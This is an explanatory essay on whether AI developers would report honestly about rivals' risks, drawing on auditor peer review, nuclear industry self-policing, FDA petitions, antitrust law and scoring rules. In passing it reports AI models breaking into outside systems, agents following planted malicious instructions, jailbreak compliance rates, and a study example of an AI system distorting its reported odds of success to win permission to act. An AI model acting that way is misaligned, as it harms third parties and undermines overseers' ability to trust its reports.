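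SEC staff wrote a report finding that reviews of the five biggest accounting firms often contained what the staff considered major mistakes, and that the final assessments often ignored them. The agency dropped the report after Harvey Pitt, who had been a lawyer for all five firms, became its chairman in 2001. CNN/Money's *SEC cut accounting report* (2002) took this account from the Wall Street Journal and noted that there was no specific information that Pitt had cancelled the report.

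None of this proves that Deloitte was returning a favour. The reviewers checked whether a firm had good procedures and followed them, but didn't directly test whether its audits were right, so a firm that badly misjudged one client could pass an honest review. Deloitte may also have worried that condemning Andersen would make investors doubt every large auditor, including Deloitte. An outsider who sees only the clean opinion can't tell these explanations apart, and an insurer reading favourable cross-reports would have the same problem.

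Hilary and Lennox tested whether clients learned anything from the reviews. They collected 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003, excluding Andersen's because it coincided with the Enron scandal, and counted how many SEC-registered clients each firm gained and lost in the year after its review.

| Opinion from the reviewers | Net change in number of clients over 12 months |
|---|---|
| Clean | +3.5% |
| Unmodified, with significant weaknesses | −0.3% |
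| Modified or adverse | −6.8% |

The reviews seem to have given clients real information, including bad news about the reviewers' competitors, rather than only confirming which firms clients already knew were bad. Hilary and Lennox found that clients hadn't been moving in the same direction in the year before the opinions came out. Clients also responded to weaknesses they couldn't have seen for themselves, but not to those they could have.

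Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that after Congress replaced peer reviews with inspections by a new public body, the inspectors still used the old reviews to pick out weaker firms for their first round.

These studies are reassuring about small firms. The median firm in Hilary and Lennox's sample had 25 staff and one SEC client. There were hundreds of possible reviewers and no two firms reviewed each other, so a reviewer had little reason to expect a favour in return. The doubts about leniency concerned five giant firms that would be dealing with each other for decades. AI developers are far more like those five, so the Andersen case probably deserves more weight here than a single case normally would. The results also measure only whether clients learned something, and Hilary and Lennox accept that reviewers may have missed serious problems.

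### Why nuclear operators were strict with each other

US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. INPO inspects plants and spreads good practice. Insurance gives operators a reason to cooperate because, according to Trout, members of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, must belong to INPO. He mentions only this membership requirement, which ties insurance to inspection results less closely than a premium that rises after a bad inspection.

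Trout, drawing on Joseph Rees's 1996 book *Hostages of Each Other*, reports that commentators have found INPO very effective, perhaps surprisingly for an industry that polices itself. In one case Rees describes, a utility ignored INPO's warnings, and INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the federal regulator. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

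The formula above would instead have predicted that leniency was very easy to keep up. Most utilities at that time sold electricity in their own territories and barely competed, so the 10 cents was close to zero and they had almost nothing to gain by running each other down.

But each operator also stood to lose from an accident at another operator's plant. Suppose again that a disaster at any of the five developers would cost each of them $20 billion. If everyone reports 0%, nobody saves money by being careful, so the true risk may rise. If it rises from 1% to 1.6% at each company, each developer's expected losses go up by $600 million a year, which equals its gain from leniency. If the risk rises further, they would all be better off telling the truth.

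This makes a strict system worthwhile for the group, but it doesn't make a single strict report worthwhile for the company that sends it. One developer's honesty would only slightly reduce the danger, and all five would share the benefit. INPO helped with that problem by delivering the criticism itself, so no utility had to accuse another on its own.

Trout says the nuclear arrangement worked because of peer pressure, a public trust that all the companies share and can easily lose, and a constant threat of regulation. Trout suggests that policymakers could strengthen these conditions for AI.

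AI developers partly meet the condition about trust, as the reaction to the 2026 break-ins showed. But a customer who stops trusting one AI company can switch to another within minutes, which electricity customers could hardly do. A developer could therefore profit from a rival's accident, as long as it isn't so bad that customers or governments turn against all AI developers.

AI developers face a weaker threat of regulation than nuclear plant operators did. President Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. States have been more aggressive, as California's suit against OpenAI shows, but a state that sues after an accident is less of a threat than a federal agency that can shut down a plant.

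The Frontier Model Forum doesn't inspect its members. Developers could form a mutual insurer that copies the nuclear industry's rule and refuses to cover any company that won't accept inspections. That might suit them better than grading each other, although they would still own the insurer.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and naked limits on output, as illegal per se, so companies can't defend them by pointing to good effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

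An agreement to report low risks would probably fall into the first group, because the premium is a price the developers pay and they would be conspiring to lower it. They might reply that a government agency sets the premium, but the agency would be using numbers they had rigged. Giving a federal agency a false answer can also be a crime, though it would be hard to prove what a company really believed about a 1% risk.

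Rivals take less legal risk by sharing assessments than by agreeing on what the assessments will say. Courts generally judge information exchanges under the rule of reason, considering how concentrated the market is and how sensitive the information is. When OpenAI and Anthropic showed each other their findings before publishing in 2025, they could say they were correcting errors. That defence would be much weaker if one had softened its paragraph on blackmail in exchange for the other softening its paragraph on jailbreaks.

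Good intentions don't help much once a court finds a naked restraint of trade. In an article on proposals for developers to slow down together, the law firm Holland & Knight wrote that a safety justification would be unlikely to save such an agreement. It cites a 1978 case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering could be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that defence.

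Holland & Knight's advice on wording also applies to cross-reports. Companies that promise to slow down collectively look much worse to a court than companies that fund safety research together and set their own schedules. It would probably be legally safer, then, for developers to agree on how to run a test than on what score to publish. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint research, gives them only partial protection.

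On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly Musk's xAI). They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow the development of competing products, and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country and are asking for an injunction and triple damages (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

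The alleged agreement took place mostly in public. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for developers to coordinate on slowing down. The plaintiffs say the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind agreed the same day, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The plaintiffs object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They don't claim the safety worries are fake, Stan noted, and cite no leaked emails or confidential witnesses.

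Amodei wrote that the government would need to give a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an antitrust exemption. The plaintiffs cite both statements as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. If a court accepts this, a developer that openly asks whether it may discuss a rival's safety could create evidence against itself, which would encourage lawyers to advise silence.

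In the AI antitrust class action, SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and move its part of the dispute to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November Law360 reported that the judge had refused to let it split off (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling was procedural, and the case hasn't yet reached the question of whether the companies broke the law.

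The suit concerns the speed of development, so it wouldn't settle how courts treat cross-reports even if the plaintiffs won. The plaintiffs also don't object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A developer that sends an agency its own assessment of a rival, at the agency's request, is doing something similar and should be fairly safe if it hasn't discussed the assessment with other developers first.

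Antitrust law can help break up an explicit deal to trade low scores. The Justice Department has long offered not to prosecute the first company that confesses to a cartel, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. But the Sherman Act requires an agreement, so five developers may not violate it if they never discuss their reports and simply learn over several surveys that giving low scores earns them low scores in return.

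## What happens when companies warn regulators about a rival's product?

A developer that independently gives an agency its view of a rival faces little legal risk under cartel law, but it may still have a reason to exaggerate. The best evidence of what happens to such warnings comes from medicines, because drug companies have warned regulators about each other's products for decades and researchers have counted how often the regulators agreed.

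### Petitions against generic drugs

When the patents on a brand-name drug expire, other companies can sell cheaper copies, called generics, once the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them. Anyone with a concern about a copy can send the FDA a citizen petition. Most petitions against generics awaiting approval come from the makers of the brand-name drugs, who typically ask for extra tests or question whether the body absorbs the copy at the same rate as the original.

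*Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* (Carrier, 2018) reports that the FDA denied 92% of citizen petitions of this kind filed from 2011 to 2015, and 98% of those filed within six months of the expiry of a patent or other exclusive right.

The FDA's own figures look milder. Its *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* covers 265 petitions that the agency resolved between fiscal years 2008 and 2023. The agency denied 71%, granted 4% and gave mixed answers to 22%, and the petitioners withdrew the rest.

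Most of the gap comes from the mixed answers. In *Citizen Petitions*, Carrier and Minniti (2016) read 23 of them and counted 17 as denials, because the part the FDA granted was often a formality. In the FDA's table for 2011 to 2015, outright denials make up 69%, and adding every mixed answer brings the share to 93%. The two sets of petitions don't match exactly, but the 92% denial rate depends on how Carrier and Minniti classified the mixed answers. Even by the FDA's count, only 3 of 105 petitions succeeded in full.

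The FDA's denial of a petition doesn't by itself prove bad faith, because the company may have been honestly mistaken. The timing of some petitions is more suspicious. *The Burden on Society from Eleventh-Hour "Citizen Petitions"* (Feldman, 2020) reports that the FDA took about four years on average to approve a generic, yet some brand-name companies raised their concerns only in the last few months before approval. Bayer filed one petition the day before its patent on Mirena, a contraceptive device, expired.

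### How a rejected petition can still pay

Suppose a drug earns its maker an extra $3 million for each day without a generic competitor, and a petition to the FDA costs $1 million to prepare. (Both figures are invented.) A petition with only a 1% chance of delaying the generic by 100 days would bring in $3 million on average. The company profits from any delay while the FDA considers the petition, even if the FDA ultimately rejects it.

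In 2007, Congress tried to stop companies from using petitions to delay generic drugs. Under the law it passed, a petition can delay a generic only if the FDA decides that a delay is necessary to protect public health, and the agency must answer within a set time, currently 150 days. By the FDA's own account, the law works fairly well. Up to 2015, the agency found that only six petitions had delayed products, eight in all, by between 9 and 138 days, and in fiscal year 2023 it found no delays.

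But the FDA doesn't count a petition as causing delay if it answers within the deadline. It often denied a petition and approved the generic on the same day, which could mean it had held the approval until it answered.

Feldman estimated the cost of such delays. From 249 petitions filed between 2000 and 2012, she looked for cases where the agency rejected the petition and approved the generic within one business day of each other, and the maker began selling the generic within a week. She then studied four of these petitions, all concerning common drugs such as treatments for depression and high blood pressure. Together they delayed generics by 521 days and cost patients and insurers $1.9 billion, or about $3.6 million a day.

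Feldman considers this estimate low because it leaves out petitions that companies combined with other delaying tactics. But it could be too high for the four she chose. Carrier points out that the FDA may decide on a petition early and postpone the announcement until the generic is ready, perhaps to avoid a lawsuit. In that case the petition would not have delayed the generic, though the dates would look the same.

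ViroPharma, which made the antibiotic Vancocin, was the most persistent petitioner. Arnold Ventures (2026) counts 43 petitions and three lawsuits against the FDA between 2006 and 2012. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, counted 24 petitions and 22 other filings. Both counts total 46, so Arnold Ventures probably used "petitions" loosely. The FTC alleged that the filings had no supporting clinical data and delayed generics at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

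Such petitions have since become rare. The FDA received only four in fiscal year 2023. The agency thinks its 2019 guidance may have helped, because in it the agency threatened to report companies to the FTC if they petitioned mainly to cause delay, and to mention those cases in its annual reports. It found no such case in 2023. Patents, prices and the drugs coming up for approval also changed over these years, so the guidance may not fully explain the decline.

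The FDA has long had the power to dismiss a petition quickly, but as of 2018 it had never done so. To use this power, the agency must show that the company's main purpose was delay and that the petition raised no valid scientific issue on its face. It called this standard extremely difficult to meet, since a petition doesn't reveal its author's motives. An official reading one AI developer's warning about another would have the same difficulty judging motive.

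The petitions also harmed people outside the dispute. The law requires the FDA to handle these petitions before other matters, including other petitions that may raise important public health concerns. The agency met its deadlines partly by taking staff off other work. If AI developers could flood an agency with warnings about each other, a warning from an independent researcher might have to wait.

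### Teva and the eye injections

European competition authorities have punished companies for disparaging a rival's medicine. In October 2024 the European Commission fined Teva, an Israeli drugmaker, over its multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone. It found that Teva had systematically spread misleading information about a competing product, according to its announcement, *Commission fines Teva €462.6 million over misuse of the patent system*. The competitor was Synthon, the only other company with an authorised drug in Europe containing the same active ingredient, ABC News reported in *EU Commission fines Teva $500 million*.

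Rival versions may have been 80% cheaper, according to Daily Sabah's *EU slaps Israeli generic drugmaker Teva with 500M antitrust fine*. Teva rejected the Commission's reasoning and said it would appeal. The €462.6 million fine also covers the Commission's finding that Teva misused the patent system, so it doesn't show what the false statements alone would have cost.

The Avastin case is closer to what an AI regulator would face, because the companies made claims to health authorities while scientists were still testing the drug. Avastin is a cancer drug, but doctors noticed that it also helped patients with macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. In France an injection cost €30 to €40, while Lucentis, the approved eye drug, cost €1,161 when it went on sale.

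In France, Roche sold Avastin and Novartis sold Lucentis. Roche owned Genentech, which had developed both drugs and earned licence fees from Lucentis. Novartis held a third of the votes in Roche. All three companies lost money when doctors chose Avastin over Lucentis. These ties gave Roche a reason to overstate the danger of its own product, although shared ownership can also make competitors lenient with each other.

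In 2020 the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Novartis €385 million, and Roche and Genentech €60 million. Its *Treatment for AMD* accuses Novartis of presenting trial results selectively. Novartis also publicised a change to Avastin's official safety information without mentioning that the same change had been made to Lucentis's. It also told doctors they could face civil or criminal liability for prescribing Avastin.

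Roche took months to supply samples for a publicly funded trial. The authority said alarming messages from the companies directly influenced the French health ministry's July 2012 decision to prohibit the use of Avastin in the eye. Ten months later, the trial found the two drugs equally effective, with no identifiable difference in safety.

The companies' best defence was that the risk was uncertain at the time. The Paris Court of Appeal accepted much of this argument in 2023 and annulled the authority's decision. It held that drug companies could contribute to a public debate about an uncertain risk if they did so accurately and with restraint. It also found that Avastin couldn't lawfully compete with Lucentis because of a French law restricting unapproved uses of medicines.

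France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, partly overturned that ruling in its *Arrêt du 25 juin 2025* (2025). According to VBB's *French Supreme Court Reinstates €444 Million Fines on Novartis, Roche and Genentech* (2025), the lower court should have asked whether Novartis's messages had an anticompetitive purpose and whether Avastin was at least a potential competitor. Despite the headline, VBB notes that the case was not final and went back to the lower court.

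Italy fined Roche and Novartis about €180 million in total for coordinating their claims about Avastin. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that competitors who agree to spread misleading safety information during scientific uncertainty break competition law, and that authorities needn't prove the agreement affected the market. This rule wouldn't cover an AI developer that exaggerated a rival's risk on its own, because it applies only to agreements.

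### What American law does about false warnings

US law gives companies a lot of room to ask the government to act against their competitors. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named for Supreme Court cases from 1961 and 1965, antitrust law doesn't punish a company for petitioning the government, even if it wants to hurt a rival. In the 1961 case, railways had run a publicity campaign, partly through groups that looked independent, to get laws passed against truckers. The Court held that the Sherman Act didn't apply to the campaign.

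The doctrine has an exception for shams. Under a test the Supreme Court set in 1993, a lawsuit is a sham only if it is so baseless that no reasonable person could expect to win it, and the company that filed it wanted to hurt its competitor through the process itself, whatever the outcome. When a company files a series of complaints, some courts apply a less demanding test and ask whether it filed them without regard to their merits.

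A federal appeals court never decided whether ViroPharma's dozens of filings were a sham, although they had looked like an ideal test of this exception. The FTC sued in 2017, after another drug company, Shire, had bought ViroPharma. The court dismissed the case in 2019 because the filings had stopped in 2012, and the FTC had sued under a statute that covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law.

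A single inflated probability would be much harder to challenge than 43 filings. Suppose a developer believes a rival has a 1% chance of causing a disaster but reports 3%. There is so little evidence about disasters that many reasonable people might say 3%, so the report isn't baseless, even though the developer doesn't believe it.

The protection depends on who receives the report. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the private association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, supposedly because it gave off toxic fumes in a fire. Plastic lost, 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the protection didn't cover this campaign, because the association wasn't a government body. AI developers that report to a private insurer could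 lose the protection for the same reason, but answers to Trout's survey would probably be protected because a federal agency runs it.

The federal false-statements law is the one most likely to cover a deliberate exaggeration. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a false statement to a federal agency about something that matters to its work can go to prison for up to five years. An estimate is an opinion, but the Supreme Court said in a 2015 securities case that an opinion can be an untrue statement if the speaker doesn't hold it.

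Proving that a developer lied to a regulator about a rival's product would take evidence of what the developer believed, such as an internal memo that puts the risk at 1% when its warning gave a higher figure. A careful company could avoid writing such a memo. It could also ask ten of its researchers for estimates, get answers between 0.5% and 5%, and send the agency one near the top. A prosecutor would struggle to call that estimate a lie, because someone at the company would sincerely believe it.

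Trade libel is narrower still, because the rival would have to prove that the developer made a false statement of fact about the rival's product, knew it was false or didn't care, and caused a specific financial loss, such as a cancelled contract. A probability estimate would rarely count as a statement of fact. Complaints to officials often have additional legal protection, and many states let defendants seek early dismissal of suits over public statements and recover their legal fees. The federal law on false advertising covers commercial promotion, so it normally wouldn't apply to a letter to a regulator.

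### What European law does about them

European law demands more honesty, but only from powerful companies. In the leading case, AstraZeneca gave patent offices misleading information about when it was first allowed to sell its ulcer drug Losec, which won it longer protection in some countries. The European Commission fined it €60 million in 2005, the EU's General Court cut the fine to €52.5 million, and the Court of Justice upheld that decision in 2012.

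The courts treated this as an abuse of a dominant position. They looked at whether the information was misleading and could restrict competition, and the Commission didn't have to prove that AstraZeneca had acted in bad faith. An exaggerated AI warning would therefore be easier to punish in Europe than in the United States, since the case wouldn't depend on a memo showing bad faith. But the developer would have to be dominant in some market, which is hard to show when four or five companies sell similar models and customers can easily switch.

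| Rule | What someone would have to prove | Would it catch a developer that believes 1% and reports 3%? |
|---|---|---|
| US antitrust law, under the sham exception | The report was baseless and the reporter wanted to use the process itself as a weapon | Almost never for a single report |
| US false-statements offence | The reporter knowingly misled a federal agency on something that mattered | Yes, if documents or witnesses show that it believed 1% |
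| Trade libel | A false statement of fact, made knowingly or recklessly, and a specific loss | Probably not |
| EU law on abuse of dominance | A dominant company misled an authority in a way that could restrict competition | Possibly, especially if it left out evidence |

All of these rules work better against a false fact, such as an invented test score, than against an inflated probability.

### What a warning does to the company that receives it

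A rival's warning can hurt a company even if the regulator ignores it. Musk's scheme, in which rivals would test each other's models before release, depends on this. Ehsan quotes him as saying that if a company released a model after a rival had raised a red flag, "the liability in that case would be enormous".

A competitor's warning would help anyone who sues the company over its product. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and the company can argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. A dated letter from a competitor weakens that argument. US courts usually reject second-hand statements as proof of their contents, but a victim can still use the letter to show that the company had been warned. If the company disregarded a serious risk, a jury may also award punitive damages.

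As an invented example, suppose a fault could cause $2 billion of harm and would cost $20 million to fix. The developer puts the chance of harm at 0.5%, so the expected loss is $10 million and it can reasonably decide against the fix. A rival then warns that the chance is 5%, which makes the expected loss $100 million. If the developer skips the fix and the harm occurs, a court that accepts the rival's figure would probably find the developer careless. An exaggerated warning therefore pressures the developer to spend $20 million unnecessarily, while the rival only has to write a letter.

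The developer's cheaper option is to repeat the rival's test, check whether the claim is correct and record its reasoning. That record would be a good defence if the developer turned out to be wrong. The developer can do this easily if the warning includes reproducible evidence, but has nothing to test if the warning is only a number.

Musk's argument works only if the warning concerns the harm that actually happens, so a letter about biological weapons wouldn't be much use in a lawsuit over a model that hacked a bank. The victim must still prove that the model caused the harm, and courts have had little practice deciding what reasonable care means for an AI developer.

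The threat of lawsuits may also keep companies away from voluntary testing, because a company that lets rivals test its models collects written warnings that a victim could later use in court. Ehsan thinks this makes voluntary schemes unstable and that a rule covering every developer would solve the problem. A similar fear might lead companies to discourage warnings or send them through lawyers, although deliberately avoiding knowledge can also look bad in court.

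Warnings would matter less under strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Victims wouldn't need a competitor's letter to show carelessness, but it could still help them win punitive damages. Kahn (2026) reported in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that the idea was gaining support in October 2026, though he said it might not work and might curtail open-source AI.

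### Anthropic's claim about DeepSeek

AI developers make public claims about their rivals, and outsiders have since checked some of them. In February 2025, Amodei told the podcast ChinaTalk that Anthropic had tested whether models would provide information about biological weapons that people can't easily find elsewhere. He said DeepSeek's model did worse than basically any other Anthropic had tested, and that it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He didn't think the model was dangerous yet, but thought later ones might be.

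Amodei had a stake in this claim. DeepSeek had just released a cheap model that competed with Claude and unsettled investors in American technology companies. A few days earlier, he had published an essay arguing for strict limits on advanced chip exports to China. Anthropic didn't publish the test, so outsiders couldn't repeat it.

Other tests had similar results. Within days of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 harmful prompts on it, and it blocked none of them. Some American models did almost as badly. Meta's largest Llama model at the time failed to block 96% of the prompts and OpenAI's GPT-4o failed to block 86%, though OpenAI's o1-preview failed to block only 26%. Cisco sells security products for AI, so it had a commercial interest of its own.

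The most thorough check came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US federal body that tests AI models, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

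These results support Amodei's general claim that DeepSeek's models had weak safeguards, but they don't confirm his specific claim about biological weapons, because the government ran a different test. The testers weren't neutral about China. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Still, the gap between 94% and 8% is large, and other laboratories can download DeepSeek's models and test them.

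### Copying by Chinese developers

Accusations that Chinese companies copy American models are much harder to check. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek, and in February 2026 it told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to take advantage of American developers' work. Anthropic published its own accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax the same month.

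Both companies would gain if officials believed them. Customers might avoid a product they thought was stolen, and Anthropic said the copying strengthened the case for export controls on chips. The claim of copying also helps American developers explain to investors why a rival with fewer chips has nearly caught up.

Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000, less than 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Focusing on DeepSeek therefore gives the wrong idea of who did most of the alleged copying. Anthropic traced the accounts using internet addresses, account details and information from other companies. Outsiders can't check the attributions without Anthropic's records.

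An investigation can also look more independent than it is. In April 2025 a US House committee concluded that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation. The committee's evidence included a statement from OpenAI, so an official who treated OpenAI and the committee as separate sources would have counted some of the evidence twice.

DeepSeek responded later that year, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company said it hadn't deliberately trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, though its basic training data came from web pages that contained many of those models' answers. Lewis Tunstall, a researcher at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, couldn't rule out copying, but thought other groups' attempts to reproduce the method showed that it could work without copying. His judgement covers only R1, and nobody independent has settled the 2026 accusations.

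### xAI's missing safety report

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing a report on its safety tests, which the other leading American developers usually did for major models. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this reckless. Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's approach to safety "completely irresponsible". He added that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor.

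The researchers who said xAI had not published a report on Grok 4 worked for companies that stood to gain a little if customers lost trust in Grok. Their own reputations were also at stake, and a false claim would have embarrassed them because anyone could check xAI's website for the report. Their claim was true, as xAI did not publish the report until August, about six weeks after it released Grok 4.

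The missing report didn't prove that Grok was dangerous or that xAI hadn't tested it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said at the time that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. The report, published later, showed that Grok 4 outscored human experts on some tests of biology knowledge, so a reader might reasonably have wanted it before the release.

The critics' own companies were also open to criticism. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April 2025, saying it wasn't a frontier model. That July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Musk had once helped to fund, graded the developers' safety practices. It gave xAI a D, OpenAI a C and Anthropic a C+. No developer came close to an A, though the ranking roughly matched the one the rival researchers had implied.

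### The disputes of 2026

In 2026, the arguments moved from particular models to the industry as a whole. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), two events that summer prompted them. One was the news that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems, and the other was the release of Kimi K3, a Moonshot model that matched those of the leading developers and that anyone could download and modify.

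Technology executives published competing accounts of the danger and recommended different remedies. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed that an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, test models before release. Google keeps its best models private, so rules on releasing powerful models could hurt companies like Moonshot more than Google, at least if the rules applied in China.

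In September, Musk called it absurd that Anthropic and OpenAI talked of a 10% chance of wiping out humanity and then asked investors how many shares they wanted, 凤凰网 reported in *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026). He still thought people should believe the companies when they call their models extremely dangerous. Anthropic was planning to sell shares at the time, reportedly at a valuation of about $2 trillion. OpenAI had ruled out selling shares in 2026, partly for safety reasons.

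Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the same conference that safety is mainly an engineering problem, and that developers should concentrate on building AI safely instead of slowing down. Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies in the race and would lose sales in a slowdown, so people who play down the danger can have as much at stake as those who emphasize it.

### Are the warnings an attempt to capture regulation?

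Critics say leading developers exaggerate the danger of AI to get rules that smaller competitors can't afford, a form of regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said Anthropic was using dubious studies to scare people so that regulators would wipe out open-source models.

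Testing rules could plausibly burden smaller developers more than large ones. If every developer had to spend $50 million a year on testing, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion and 10% for one with $500 million. Ehsan similarly warns that, under compulsory cross-testing, two dominant companies certifying each other could keep newcomers out without making anyone much safer.

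Amodei responded to the accusation by pointing out that Anthropic had supported a California safety law that exempted companies with revenue below $500 million a year. He also argued that Anthropic had no interest in hurting start-ups, because many are its customers.

General warnings also hurt the companies that make them. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, AI-linked shares fell around the world, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 10% in a day, La Tercera reported. A company preparing to sell its own shares had good reason to avoid such a fall. The warnings may also impress investors, since a product that frightens its makers sounds powerful, but a $2 trillion company can advertise in ways that carry less risk.

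The critics and Anthropic could both be partly right, because a company can believe its warnings and still prefer the remedies that suit it. California's exemption is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups. But the exemption doesn't help large companies that give their models away, and LeCun was defending those companies' models.

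## Can payments make developers report honestly about their rivals?

Courts can rarely punish a developer for an inflated probability, so an insurer that wants honest cross-reports might try paying for them, as Trout's survey would. Economists have designed payment rules that work well for people who don't care how their answers are used. A developer does care, so the payment has to outweigh its interest in how the insurer uses the report. The payment needed depends mostly on what the insurer can compare the report with.

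### Forecasts that someone can check

Suppose a forecaster gives a chance of rain and pays a penalty that grows with the square of her error. If she says 70%, she is off by 30 points when it rains and by 70 points when it stays dry. If she believes 70%, she pays the least on average by saying 70%. Any other number adds more to one penalty than it takes off the other, once each is weighted by how likely she thinks that outcome is. Economists call a rule strictly proper when reporting one's true belief is the only way to get the best expected result. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) gives the squared-error rule and a logarithmic one as the common examples.

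If a developer believes the risk is p and reports r, its average penalty is k × (r − p)², plus an amount its report doesn't affect. Here k is the price of one squared percentage point of error.

Now give the reporter a stake. In the example with five developers, A gained $50 million by reporting 3% for B instead of 1%, or $25 million for each percentage point of overstatement. Call that gain g. What A earns by exaggerating is then

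g × (r − p) − k × (r − p)²

A small exaggeration costs almost nothing, because the square of a small number is tiny, so A always exaggerates a little. It stops where the next bit of exaggeration would cost as much as it earns:

r = p + g ÷ (2k)

With g at $25 million and k at $125 million, A overstates B's risk by 0.1 percentage points, reporting 1.1% instead of 1%. Each doubling of k halves this bias but never removes it. If all four rivals overstate B's risk by the same amount, B's premium rises from $1 billion to $1.1 billion, which an insurer could probably accept.

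In a year without a disaster, A's error is 1.1 points and it owes the insurer about $150 million. After a disaster, its error is 98.9 points and it owes about $1.2 trillion. The insurer would have to pay A a fixed fee of about $12 billion a year to make taking part worthwhile, and even with that fee, A couldn't pay what it owed after a disaster.

The penalty also fails because A can't pay more than it has, which is why lawsuits fail too. If A is worth $300 billion, it loses everything after a disaster whether it reported 0.1% or 10%, so only the penalty in ordinary years affects what it reports. That penalty is smaller for lower reports, so A does best by reporting about 0.1%, a tenth of what it believes, even though it has a reason to exaggerate.

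### Correcting for a stake that the insurer knows

An insurer that knows the stake may be able to correct for the bias without removing it. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study a reporter who is paid for accuracy and also earns money from the decision the report triggers. They credit the starting point to the computer scientist Craig Boutilier. When the second payment rises in a straight line with the report, as g does here, the report shifts by a predictable amount. An insurer that knows g and k can subtract 0.1 percentage points from A's reported 1.1% to recover what A believes. A can't gain by exaggerating more, since a fixed subtraction doesn't change what each extra point earns.

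g depends on how much business a developer wins when a rival pays more, which nobody has measured. If A gains 20 cents for each extra dollar on a rival's premium, rather than the 10 cents the insurer assumed, A's bias is 0.2 points and the insurer corrects only half of it.

Inspections are different because an official either visits a company or doesn't. Lovén and Tarkoma show that no straight-line rule can then be best for the official, so the official's own policy gives the reporter a reason to distort the report. Their remedy is to raise the threshold a report must meet. Their example is an AI system that reports how likely its planned action is to succeed and seeks permission to act, but the arithmetic also applies to a developer's report about a rival.

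Suppose an inspector wants to visit B whenever A believes that B's risk is at least 2%, and a visit is worth $50 million to A. With k still at $125 million, A will overstate the risk by up to 0.63 percentage points to get the visit, because 125 × 0.63² is about 50. So the inspector visits only if A reports at least 2.63%. If A believes the risk is 2% or more, it will report enough to trigger a visit. If it believes the risk is lower, the overstatement needed would cost more than the visit is worth. The inspector therefore visits the same companies as it would if A reported honestly.

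The right threshold depends only on the prize and the charge for an error, so the inspector doesn't need to know how common dangerous companies are. But the inspector does need to know what a visit is worth to A, and somebody has to observe the outcome to charge A for an error.

### Checking reports against other reports

Catastrophes are too rare to check developers' reports against what happens. If each of five developers has a 1% chance of causing one each year, a catastrophe happens about once every 20 years, and even a century of records couldn't distinguish 1% from 1.1%. Peer prediction avoids the wait by comparing each report with other people's reports. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) credits the method to Miller and colleagues, who showed in 2005 that honesty can be each person's best choice even if nobody learns the truth, provided that everyone starts from the same beliefs and expects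 the others to be honest.

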